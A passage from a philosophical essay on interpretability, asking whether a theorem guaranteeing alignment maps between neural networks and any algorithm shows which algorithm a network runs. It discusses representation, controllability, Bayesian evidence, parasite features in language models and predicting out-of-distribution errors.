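Another proposal is that an algorithm's variables must correspond to parts of the network that represent something. Jerry Fodor put the general idea in the slogan "no computation without representation". Geiger and colleagues cite Oron Shagrir, Sprevak and Michael Rescorla as suggesting that an independent theory of representation could narrow down what a system implements. On this proposal, if a network runs the three-gate algorithm, some part of it should represent that the right pair matches.

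Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, list three criteria from the literature for when a pattern of activity represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, affect the system's behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. Carrying information is not enough by itself. If someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond, an observer with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

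The coordinates in the theorem's construction too easily pass the test of carrying information, because each one identifies the entire input. The coordinate paired with the first bit therefore carries just as much information about the second. Whether the coordinates pass the test of affecting behaviour depends on what "used" means. Geiger and colleagues count such a coordinate as used, because changing it changes the output in the right way. But without an intervention, the last step of the XOR network depends only on the finished answer. If "used" means that the undisturbed network relies on the information, nothing in that layer counts as a stored first bit.

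Misrepresentation is even harder to account for. When nobody intervenes, a coordinate that gives each input its own number always has the right number, so the variable paired with it is never wrong. Geiger and colleagues describe the more general problem. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality except for one input, where it treats a mismatched pair as a match. Another algorithm has the same mistake built in and fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network's answer is correct. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the mistake, even though it fits less well, and the permissive definition gives us no reason to do so.

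The usual objection to the proposal is that it is circular. On many theories, an internal state represents what it does largely because of its causal role, and we describe that role by saying which algorithm the system runs. If so, we cannot find out what the states represent and then use this to choose between algorithms. Sprevak, Shagrir and Rescorla can avoid the circle only if something besides causal role fixes what the states represent. One candidate is the system's relation to its environment, which Ma and Kanai accept as objective, unlike an interpreter's stipulation. Another, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to Nicholas Shea, is the part a state plays when the system deals with new cases. Both require evidence that the existence proof does not provide.

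### Control that nobody can exercise

Unlike the objections above, one more depends on whether anyone can find the interventions. The statistician Paul Holland is known for the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which Geiger and colleagues take to mean manipulation that people can carry out in practice. They contrast him with the philosopher James Woodward, who requires only that manipulation be possible in principle. By Holland's standard, interventions that nobody can find would not support a causal claim, so they would not support the claim that the network runs the algorithm.

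The practical standard has awkward consequences. It would rule out the Moon's effect on the tides, because nobody can move the Moon. It would also allow a network to start running an algorithm on the day somebody invented a better search. And it admits some of the cases that critics most want to exclude. In the XOR network, control over the stored first bit is practical because anyone can look up the right activations in a table and enter them, but the network still just reads out an answer it has already computed.

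But Woodward's standard does not quite cover the theorem either. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. This assumes that we have already specified X. We lack the power to move the Moon, for example, but we can name it as X and ask what would happen to the tides if it moved. Researchers can overwrite any activation in the network, but until someone finds the map, they cannot say which feature of the layer's activity is X, so they do not know what to write. The theorem shows only that there is some feature whose alteration would have the right effects.

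Someone facing a locked safe without knowing its six-digit code is in a similar position. They can enter any of the million codes, and one will open the door, but it would be odd to say that they control the safe. Control engineers call the weaker property controllability. A system is controllable if some input would take it from any state to any other, whether or not anyone knows which input. When Geiger and colleagues write that "we are guaranteed perfect control", the guarantee is of controllability in roughly this sense. Much of it comes from the theorem's assumption that every output is reachable from every layer, since anyone who can set all of a layer's activations can then produce any output. The map adds a consistent way to label these choices with the algorithm's variables.

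Under the permissive definition, which algorithms a network runs does not depend on whether anyone has found the interventions. In the trained network for hierarchical equality, the search found the two comparing algorithms but never the copying algorithm. People who accept the definition must still say that, on the inputs used in the experiment and given the theorem's assumptions, the network ran the copying algorithm just as truly as the other two. The definition does rule out some cases, though, because the hand-built network does not run the copying algorithm under any map.

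People who reject the definition should say what more it takes to run an algorithm, unless they think no definition is possible. *Computational Implementation* (2016) takes this view. It treats physical realisation, like cause, person and knowledge, as a basic concept that we can clarify but not define in simpler terms. Sprevak objects that a science should not have to add implementation to the basic ingredients of the universe alongside the particles and forces of physics. Schweizer instead accepts a simple mapping account and concludes that running a program is something observers ascribe to a physical system, not an intrinsic property of it.

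If running an algorithm requires more than abstraction under some map, the theorem supports only a weak how-possibly claim. The possibility is epistemic, meaning that the theorem does not rule out that the network gets its answers by running this algorithm. If such abstraction is necessary for running an algorithm, the theorem shows that this algorithm meets one necessary condition. But every rival algorithm meets it too, so meeting it does not make any of them more likely than the others.

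Only people who think the map must be simple enough to learn can take the failed search for the copying algorithm as evidence that the network does not run it.

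## Whether the proof gives understanding

People who disagree about whether a network runs an algorithm can still agree that someone who has followed the proof knows something new. Whether this knowledge amounts to understanding depends on what the person wants to understand, which might be a particular network, the method researchers use to study networks, or the whole range of possible networks.

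### What someone who understands can do

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability, not a feeling. People who understand something know how its features depend on one another, so they can work out what would happen if some of them changed. They can show this by controlling the thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it to someone else. The more "what if" questions they can answer, and the more varied the questions, the better they understand it. Ylikoski takes this view of explanation from Woodward.

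The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how well someone actually understands. Frank Keil and his colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood various devices. The participants then had to explain in detail how the devices worked, answer questions that experts considered central, and read an expert's explanation. After each step they rated their original understanding again. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. People judge their knowledge of facts and procedures fairly accurately by comparison. Keil suggests that people who grasp what a part does tend to assume that they also know how its smaller parts do it. Ylikoski thinks that scientists are prone to the same illusion, partly because they often have no expert answer to compare with their own.

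Readers of the proof are at risk of this illusion too, because they can easily picture the three gates and feel that they see how the network compares the pairs. The questions they can now answer are a better test of their understanding than that feeling.

### What a reader can say about one network

Suppose a reader knows the proof and knows that the small XOR network satisfies its assumptions, but has seen neither the weights nor a map. We ask what the network would output on (0, 1) if its stored variable had the value it takes on (1, 0). If the variable is the first bit, the reader predicts 0. If it is the finished answer, the reader predicts 1. Both predictions are correct, because each describes the effect of some change to the activations. But the reader made them by running the two algorithms on paper, and would have made the same predictions about any other XOR network that satisfies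 the assumptions.

The reader cannot say which activations to change, or what would happen if someone set the second unit of the second layer to zero. A person with the weights can see immediately that the output would not change, because it depends only on the first unit. Questions about activations are therefore answered from the weights and questions about the algorithm's variables from the algorithm, while the proof adds only that some way of connecting the two exists.

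The proof also leaves open where in the network the variables are. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about exact agreement in general. Two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without that agreement showing where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. To locate the high-level variables, someone has to divide the low-level variables into groups and assign one to each high-level variable. The proof guarantees such a division only for the new coordinates, and a single new coordinate may depend on every neuron in the layer.

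One of the three questions about how-possibly claims is what people thought was impossible. Some people doubt that a network of weighted sums can share the structure of a program with separate steps. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality shows that one such network can, but a doubter could say that it works only because somebody designed it that way. The proof removes this doubt for any network that satisfies the assumptions, as long as "sharing the structure" means matching under some invertible map. It gives no reason for doubters who mean more than that to change their minds.

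The proof shows with mathematical certainty that a map exists, but it is still only epistemically possible that the network gets its answers by running the algorithm. To bring us closer to the actual explanation, evidence would have to favour one algorithm over its rivals, as when rotations matched the algorithm that researchers had planted in a network much better than they matched another.

The proof cannot favour one algorithm in this way. If someone asks whether the XOR network compares the first bit with the second or reads out a finished answer, the proof supports a "yes" to both. If all 4,096 algorithms that fit this network were equally likely beforehand, finding out which one it runs would take twelve yes-or-no questions, and the proof does not settle any of them.

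### What the proof explains about the method

The proof is much more useful to people who want to understand causal abstraction itself. They, too, can ask what would happen if things were different, but their questions are about the definition and its assumptions rather than about causes. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) considers the hypothesis that all explanations, causal or otherwise, explain by giving information about what depends on what. If that is right, a mathematical proof can explain its conclusion by showing what the conclusion depends on.

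Readers of this proof can work out several such dependences and check them on the small networks:

| Change | What follows |
|---|---|
| A layer gives two inputs the same activations | Some algorithms may no longer match; the hand-built network does not match the copying algorithm under any map |
| The layer has no coordinate to spare | A swap replaces the whole layer, so an XOR network can match the algorithm that stores the answer but not the one that stores the first bit |
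| The later layers can never produce a certain answer | No algorithm that gives this answer after a permitted swap can match |
| Only linear maps count | The XOR network matches the algorithm that stores the answer but not the one that stores the first bit |

For example, suppose the second hidden layer of an XOR network has only one unit, so there is no spare coordinate, and we match the algorithm's variable to the layer's only coordinate. Replacing this coordinate's value with its value on the source input puts the layer in exactly the state it had on that input, so the network gives the source's answer whatever the base was. That is correct for an algorithm that stores the finished answer. But an algorithm that stores the first bit still needs the base's second bit, which the layer no longer contains.

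The proof also shows how a search could find a map with an accuracy near 100% even if the network does not take the matching steps by itself. The layer retains enough information to identify the input and the later layers can produce every answer, so a flexible map can connect the two. This is a how-possibly explanation in Dray's sense, because it removes a natural reason for thinking this could not happen, which is that so good a match seems to require those steps. It makes the results with powerful maps less surprising, including those for untrained networks, which fall outside the theorem but can have the same two properties.

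The proof does not fully explain why the searches succeed, because the search for the copying algorithm failed even though a suitable map almost certainly existed. To predict which searches will succeed, researchers also need to know which maps a reversible network can represent and learn.

Sutter and colleagues connect their result to an older dispute about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that the network has, while a powerful one may compute the variable itself instead of reading it. Researchers tried limiting how much a probe could memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. The proof explains why the same problem arises for interventions, which seemed to avoid it by testing whether the information affects the network's behaviour.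 A powerful map can compute the variable from a record of the input, just as a powerful probe can, and it can also produce activations that make the network give the required answer.

This knowledge has practical uses. *Parasite Features* describes a trade-off between maps flexible enough to find complex representations and maps restricted enough to identify the right ones. It recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, and checking carefully whether the map has created the causal pathway it appears to reveal. By Ylikoski's standard, anyone who can use the proof to choose a map and design such checks understands the method better than before.

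### Whether opacity matters

An influential argument seems to suggest that people could understand a great deal without finding the interventions. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can use a model to understand something in the world even if they do not know how the model works. The main limit on their understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing they want to understand.

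Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque but give different amounts of understanding, and concludes that the difference lies in how well evidence links each network to the phenomenon it models. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. It predicts well, but some of its predictions seem to depend on earlier doctors' decisions to order a test, so it offers only possible explanations of disease. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay with 91% accuracy, and which of two women with 83%. Its makers took this as support for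 a theory about hormones before birth, although many of the features it used reflected grooming or how people pose for such pictures.

Critics have replied that Sullivan understates the problem of opacity. One of her examples is a climate model that has to calculate factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Climate scientists need not know which of several possible methods the model uses, but they do know what a factorial is. By contrast, nobody can briefly state the function that a trained network computes. Even for black-and-white images only 28 pixels wide and high, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs. If nobody knows which features a network relies on, its successful predictions may depend on accidental correlations, in which case it cannot explain the phenomenon. The critics accept that such a network can suggest hypotheses, but they consider this a weak form of understanding.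 They also deny that link uncertainty and opacity are independent, because finding out which features a network uses is a way of learning how it works.

The skin cancer network supports the critics on this last point. Knowledge about moles helps only if the network relies on the mole and not, for example, on a ruler that doctors tend to place next to suspicious ones. But the critics' argument does not show that scientists need to know every step inside the network. Knowing which features it relies on may be enough. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart asks under what conditions these networks give people explanatory understanding. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) examines Sullivan's comparison between neural networks and simplified scientific models, and treats the networks as phenomenological models.

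This dispute is about using a network to understand something else. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) separates "phenomenon understanding" from "model understanding", and people who look for algorithms in a network want model understanding. Sullivan says that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model itself works. Someone who asks how the climate model calculates factorials has to look at the program, and someone who asks which XOR algorithm a network runs is in the same position. So Sullivan's argument doesn't support the claim that people can understand a network without finding the interventions.

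Her idea of a link is still useful if we instead treat the algorithm as the model, the network as what we want to understand, and the alignment map as the link between them. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes the usual worry about opaque models, which is that parts without a clear meaning cannot support conclusions about the world. Here, by contrast, every gate in the algorithm has a clear meaning, but nobody knows what in the network it corresponds to.

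The proof does not remove link uncertainty, even though it makes the existence of a link certain. Sullivan asks for evidence that the dependences in the model are also at work in the thing it models. The proof is not evidence of this kind, because it provides a link to every rival algorithm as well. If a theorem showed that every theory of segregation fits every city, provided that we may describe the residents' moves in any way we like, it would not help anyone explain segregation in Chicago. According to Sullivan, the evidence that connected Schelling's checkerboard to real cities, though only to a limited extent, came from W. A. V. Clark's early-1990s studies of people's actual preferences.

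Sullivan also holds that the checkerboard gave some understanding before anyone had this evidence, because it showed a possible mechanism. This is probably the best argument that knowledge of possibilities is enough. But people can vary the checkerboard's mechanism and see what happens. In the version Sullivan describes, a piece moves if more than 70% of its neighbours belong to the other group, and anyone can change that number. A reader of the proof knows that a possibility exists, but has no particular map to vary and so cannot explore it in the same way.

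Sullivan leaves open whether explanations of mathematical dependences need a different kind of link. Understanding causal abstraction seems to require no empirical link, because the proof is directly about the definition researchers use. But applying the theorem to a particular trained network requires evidence, such as tests of whether different inputs ever produce the same activations.

### Theorems that narrow the options

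Other existence theorems give more information about what a successful system must contain. The classic example is Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, although their proof establishes less than that. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that it relies on strong assumptions and shows only that a regulator must respond to each state of its environment in a fixed way. A regulator that always does the same thing would then count as a model of its environment.

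Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which holds for every good regulator. An observer starts with a set of pairs, each made up of a regulator state and an environment state. Regulation succeeds in every pair, and the two systems together never leave the set. The observer then interprets each regulator state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees and its heater is on only below 22 degrees. When the heater is on, the observer interprets the thermostat as believing that the temperature is between 19 and 22 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned this way always change consistently as new information comes in.

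The theorem applies to a doorstop too. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer gives it a single belief that never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and stress that interpretations of this kind belong to the observer as much as to the system. We therefore learn little from the fact that a system has a model in their sense until we examine how its beliefs change. The theorem about networks is even more permissive in one respect, because whoever builds an alignment map can start from any algorithm that solves the task, while the observer has to base the thermostat's beliefs on what happens in the room.

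Richens and colleagues obtain a more specific result by asking more of the agent. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. It has to achieve goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine every transition probability P with an error of at most

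√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle 5,001.

To recover the probabilities, one gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals, such as making an action succeed at most 20 times out of 50 or more than 20 times. A competent agent tends to pursue the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice shows roughly how often the action succeeds. Repeating the choice with other numbers narrows the estimate. In experiments with twenty states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error.

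This theorem is more informative than the one about networks because it excludes something. If an action succeeds half the time, a sufficiently competent agent's choices cannot yield an estimate of 0.9. The person recovering the probabilities also doesn't need to know them beforehand, since the procedure uses only the agent's choices, whereas the person building the alignment map in the theorem about networks gets the required outputs by running the algorithm. Some agents also lack the structure. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only at goals about the next state.

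*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) distinguishes between what a system can use to solve a task and what the task requires. Older results show that an agent can act optimally by using a model of the world. The paper aims to show that good average performance on certain prediction tasks requires an agent to have predictive internal states. It draws a similar contrast with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that anyone whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency behaves as if they were maximising expected utility, given some set of beliefs. An observer may be able to assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random, so such an assignment does not show that the agent has learned anything.

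Different abilities require different knowledge. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, but an agent that only has to achieve new goals in the same environment may not need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to less general agents and to agents that cannot observe everything. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) is about what agents must remember when they aren't told which task or environment they face.

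Even these results show only what information an agent's behaviour contains, not which algorithm produces that behaviour. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking at any activations, and they note that they have not shown that the agent uses this information to plan. An agent that looked up every choice in an enormous table would give the same results as one that calculated the consequences of its actions.

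### What the proof says about possible networks

Theorems about competent agents distinguish between possible systems. If an agent can achieve long sequences of goals, its choices must contain some information about its environment. The theorem about networks does not distinguish between the networks it covers, because for each of them, every algorithm for the task has a suitable map. It does show that a network needs no special design or training method to have such a map, beyond what the assumptions require.

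This knowledge about possible networks matters when researchers compare two systems. Suppose they match two networks with very different designs to the three-gate algorithm and conclude that both solve the task in the same way. If they allowed any invertible map, the matches don't support this conclusion, because both networks would match the algorithm even if they worked quite differently. Neuroscientists must also choose which maps to allow when they compare brains with computational models. Geiger and colleagues report that neuroscientists usually fit linear maps to recordings of neural activity, but that some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others think linear maps may be too restrictive.

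## Whether the proof yields anything that can be tested

A match under an unrestricted map cannot distinguish between two networks or between two rival algorithms for the same network, and a little probability theory makes this precise.

Evidence supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more likely if the first is true than if the second is. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and we update the odds by multiplying them by it:

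new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the first is true) / P(evidence, if the second is true)

Suppose someone gives odds of three to one that the small XOR network reads out a finished answer rather than storing the first bit and comparing it with the second. They then learn from the theorem that some map matches the network to the algorithm that stores the first bit. The network satisfies the theorem's assumptions however it gets its answers, so such a map was certain to exist under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds stay at three to one.

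The proof can still change how strongly other evidence supports a claim. Suppose a researcher thinks that a search with a powerful map would succeed 95% of the time if a network runs the algorithm and 5% of the time if it does not. A success then multiplies the odds that the network runs the algorithm by 19. The theorem gives the researcher reason to raise the second figure, because it guarantees that a map exists in both cases. If they raise it to 90%, a success multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. The theorem does not fix the figure, since a search can fail to find a map that exists. But in the experiment with three pairs of objects, the powerful map did nearly as well for the rival algorithm as for the one the researchers had planted.

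The claim that some map exists is partly testable. It is false if the network and the algorithm ever give different answers when nobody intervenes, or if the network has too few layers or units to represent the algorithm's variables. Anyone can check for both without a map, by running the network and counting its layers and units. Failed searches for a map cannot refute the claim, because a more powerful map might still succeed.

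### Narrower claims

The claim that a linear map exists is riskier. A short proof earlier showed that it is false for the XOR network and the algorithm that stores the first bit. There are 4,096 algorithms that fit this network, which is small enough for us to count how many of them each family of maps can match.

With a linear map, swapping one coordinate changes h1, the unit that determines the output, by q(source) − q(base), where q = αh1 + βh2 and the weights α and β depend on the map. The output is 1 if the new h1 is above 0.5. The twelve swaps between different inputs give twelve such conditions. In the plane with axes α and β, the boundaries of these conditions form eight lines that divide the plane into 28 regions. All the maps in a region give the same twelve outputs, so each region corresponds to one algorithm. The rotations form a circle that passes through twelve of the regions.

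| Maps allowed | Algorithms that match, out of 4,096 |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | 2 |
| Rotations | 12 |
| Linear maps | 28 |
| Any invertible map | 4,096 |

These counts leave out matches that depend on h1 landing exactly on 0.5.

For an algorithm picked at random from the 4,096, the claim that a linear map matches it would be false more than 99% of the time, so finding the claim true would be informative. Narrowing 4,096 candidates to 28 gives about as much information as answering seven of the twelve yes-or-no questions needed to identify one algorithm.

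The 28 still include algorithms that nobody would attribute to the network. Even one of the two single-neuron matches is of this kind. Swapping h2 alone never changes the output, so h2 matches an algorithm that stores something and then ignores it. Restricting the maps makes the test harder to pass, but an algorithm that passes may still be wrong.

### Maps for a model in training

The theorem puts no limit on how complex the map may be, so it leaves open how complex a map real networks need. Sutter and colleagues measured this in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model as it learned to complete sentences with the right name. The eight-layer map matched the model at every stage of training, and a four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at around step 1,000. They suggest that the model had by then learned mainly how common each word is, so its activations contained little information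 about the particular sentence. Maps with one or two layers matched the model perfectly later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

Simpler maps also improved gradually as the small networks for hierarchical equality trained. In both cases, the complexity a map needed fell as the network learned its task. This result could have been different, so it provides information about trained networks that the theorem does not.

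Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that training makes the model store the variable along a straight direction, and that linear maps are therefore the right ones to use, but they cannot justify it formally. They add that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the linear map may also partly learn the task.

The argument also needs the premise that a good map should succeed only when the model does. That is reasonable for an untrained model, since an algorithm cannot be an abstraction of a model that gives different answers. But the argument shows only that linear maps are less likely to indicate wrongly that a model can do the task, and we can check whether it can by running it. When the model learns the task, its answers start to match those of every algorithm for the task at the same time. A map whose accuracy follows the model's performance is therefore weak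 evidence about which of these algorithms the model has learned.

Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. Researchers with independent reasons to think a feature is linear can use only linear maps. Others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

### Tens of thousands of explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows how many candidate explanations can pass even when every variable must correspond to particular neurons. Its networks are small enough for a computer to check the candidates one by one. The first network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR.

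The researchers used two methods. In one, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They found perfect matches for both algorithms they tried, 159 in all after discarding any that a more inclusive match already covered. In the other, they started with circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85 circuits and could interpret each as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 further explanations.

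As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of matches for given algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but the improvement levelled off after four gates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem, with 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

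These totals exaggerate the disagreement for some purposes. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons they assign to the same algorithm. Both can be right if the network computes the same thing twice. The 159 matches for the XOR network contain only two candidates for the algorithm it runs. But there may be more, because the researchers tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed in this network.

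The paper reports that simplicity could not single out one explanation in these experiments either, and raises the question of whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different account.

The paper also considers whether uniqueness matters. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but predict the same result for every experiment, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. A researcher who wants only to predict and control a network could choose between explanations in the same way. But unlike the two formulations of mechanics, two explanations of a network that agree about every swap so far may disagree about the next input, or about what happens when someone switches off a particular neuron, and researchers can test those disagreements.

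### Joining two unrelated directions

One of the 28 linear matches for the XOR network shows how an algorithm can pass for the wrong reason. The unit h2 numbers the four inputs from 1 to 4 and has no effect on the output. Now take this map:

new coordinates = (h2, h1 − h2)

If we swap the first coordinate and apply the inverse map, h2 becomes the source's number, and h1 changes by the difference between the source's number and the base's. Suppose the base is (0, 1), whose number is 2 and whose h1 is 1. If the source is (1, 0), whose number is 3, h1 rises to 2 and the output is 1. If the source is (0, 0), whose number is 1, h1 falls to 0 and the output is 0.

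The map therefore perfectly matches an algorithm that stores the input's number and compares it with the number of the actual input. The output is 1 if the stored number is higher and 0 if it is lower. If the two are equal, as they always are without an intervention, the algorithm gives the ordinary XOR answer. The network doesn't run this algorithm. The map reads a number that the network doesn't use, and uses it to change the value of the unit that determines the output.

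*Parasite Features* is about matches of this sort. It starts with a thought experiment about a model that writes good English and has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. We copy the model and add one neuron to the copy, which is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

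Nothing in the copy depends on the new neuron, but a map can still make it look as if gender controls the verb. With a linear map, a swap of one coordinate has this form:

new state = base state + ( r · (source state − base state) ) w

The map reads direction r and writes to direction w. Let g be the neuron's activation and n the position along the verb direction, where −1 means singular and +1 means plural. Both "the man" and "the woman" have n = −1, but g is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". If the map reads g and writes equally to g and n, swapping from "the woman" into "the man" raises both by 2, so n becomes +1 and the model continues with "are".

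A wide range of multipliers works. Suppose the neuron's activation varies between 0.9 and 1.1 in size, and the verb is reliably singular below n = −0.2 and reliably plural above n = 0.2. A swap from a woman into a man must raise n by more than 1.2. The two activations differ by at least 1.8, so the map must multiply the difference by more than 0.67. A swap between two women must leave the verb singular. Here the two activations differ by at most 0.2, so the multiplier must stay below 4. Any multiplier between 0.67 and 4 meets both requirements.

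Rotations are safer because they must read and write along the same direction and cannot amplify a difference. In this example, a rotation could raise n by at most half the difference in g, or 1.1, which is too little. If the neuron's activations were larger than 1.2 in magnitude, a rotation could succeed too. *Parasite Features* proves that rotations can produce such matches, though under stricter conditions than linear maps require.

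Real models have directions that separate sentences by gender, although no one has added a neuron for the purpose. In Pythia-1B, as reported earlier, a map joined such a direction to the verb. The researchers tried two more models, using a map that rotates the layer and then applies a linear change to two coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best such map made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figure was about 12 times for both kinds of map. Rotations may therefore have found a parasite in GPT-2 Medium, but the researchers leave this open.

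They also trained a map to make Llama-3.1-8B's judgment of a sentence's sentiment depend on whether its noun was about food or entertainment. The model had to classify sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative, which should depend on the adjectives. On sentences with new words, the map multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other by 37.

The carried one in addition is a more plausible hypothesis than the sentiment example, because people do carry when they add. Swapping its supposed value changed Llama's answers by ten, as it should if the model carries. The researchers then trained maps to make the same swap change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, and each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. If the model stored a carried one, there would be no reason for swapping it to change the answer by 7. We would therefore expect roughly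 the same success with ten whether or not the model carries.

As a control for the removal experiment reported earlier, the researchers removed two random directions instead of the map's. The model then got 99.12% of sums right on average, give or take 0.13, compared with 98.8% when they removed the map's directions. Removing the map's directions caused about three more errors per thousand sums than removing random ones. That is slightly more than the random variation, but far less than we would expect if addition depended on these directions. The model might still carry in some other way, such as by storing the carried one non-linearly.

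Defenders of such maps can reply that the explanation still allows prediction and manipulation, an argument that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports from an earlier dispute over a similar illusion. Parasites do allow manipulation, since someone can use the map to get a plural verb after "the woman". But a researcher who took the map as an account of how the model normally works would wrongly predict that it writes "the woman are" without intervention.

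### Beyond the inputs already tested

Geiger and colleagues agree with the defenders of such maps that for some purposes any map is good enough. If the aim is to explain one precisely specified behaviour of one network at one time, they find it hard to see what more anyone could want. But they argue that researchers are almost never in that position. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know about the rest, including how it will behave after further training. What counts as part of a "task" is also usually open-ended and only vaguely described.

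Their example is a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If we think the child compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with new objects too, such as arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the original test did not show a general grasp of sameness.

Testing with a new kind of object can distinguish some rival algorithms without anyone examining the internal computation. A table that lists the sixteen verdicts for objects of 0 and 1 has no entry for arrows, whereas an algorithm that compares objects can handle them. But an algorithm that compares both pairs and one that compares only the left pair as a separate step will both give the same answers for arrows, so nothing the child says or does in the task will distinguish them.

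Sometimes an unusual input is enough to show that a description is wrong. In the earlier example, the model's two inputs are always equal in practice, but someone who can set them separately can test the model on (1, 0). The description that names the wrong input as the cause predicts an output of 0, and the model gives 1.

Geiger and colleagues think that an algorithm helps with prediction only if the network can fit new inputs into it. When the network first receives an arrow, the part that corresponds to B2 has to take the right value by itself. That is unlikely if the map is too different from how the network works. The theorem's table contains no arrows, and the map for the untrained Pythia model failed on new names.

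### Predicting when a model will be wrong

A located variable should therefore help predict how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wanted to predict whether the model's answer to a question would be right, without knowing the right answer.

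Their best method, counterfactual simulation, assumes that a model that answers reliably does so in one systematic way. If the usual variable is missing or garbled on a new input, a right answer would be partly luck. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the method works like this:

1. Collect sentences that the model completes correctly, and use distributed alignment search to locate the variable that determines whether to output the first or the second name.
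2. Run the model on a new sentence, and copy the value of that variable into several of the old sentences.
3. Check how often the model then gives the name that the copied value calls for. The more often it does, the more likely its answer to the new sentence is to be right.

The researchers compared this with two common methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last word of the prompt. They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

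Each of the five tasks had two changes that should not matter to a model that has understood the task. For example, one task asks whether an item costs between two amounts, and one change was to write the prices in a different currency. The table covers one change per task and the best version of each method.

| Task, and what changed | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
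|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits; new currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with a name; names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts; different worked examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions; distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction; new wording | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

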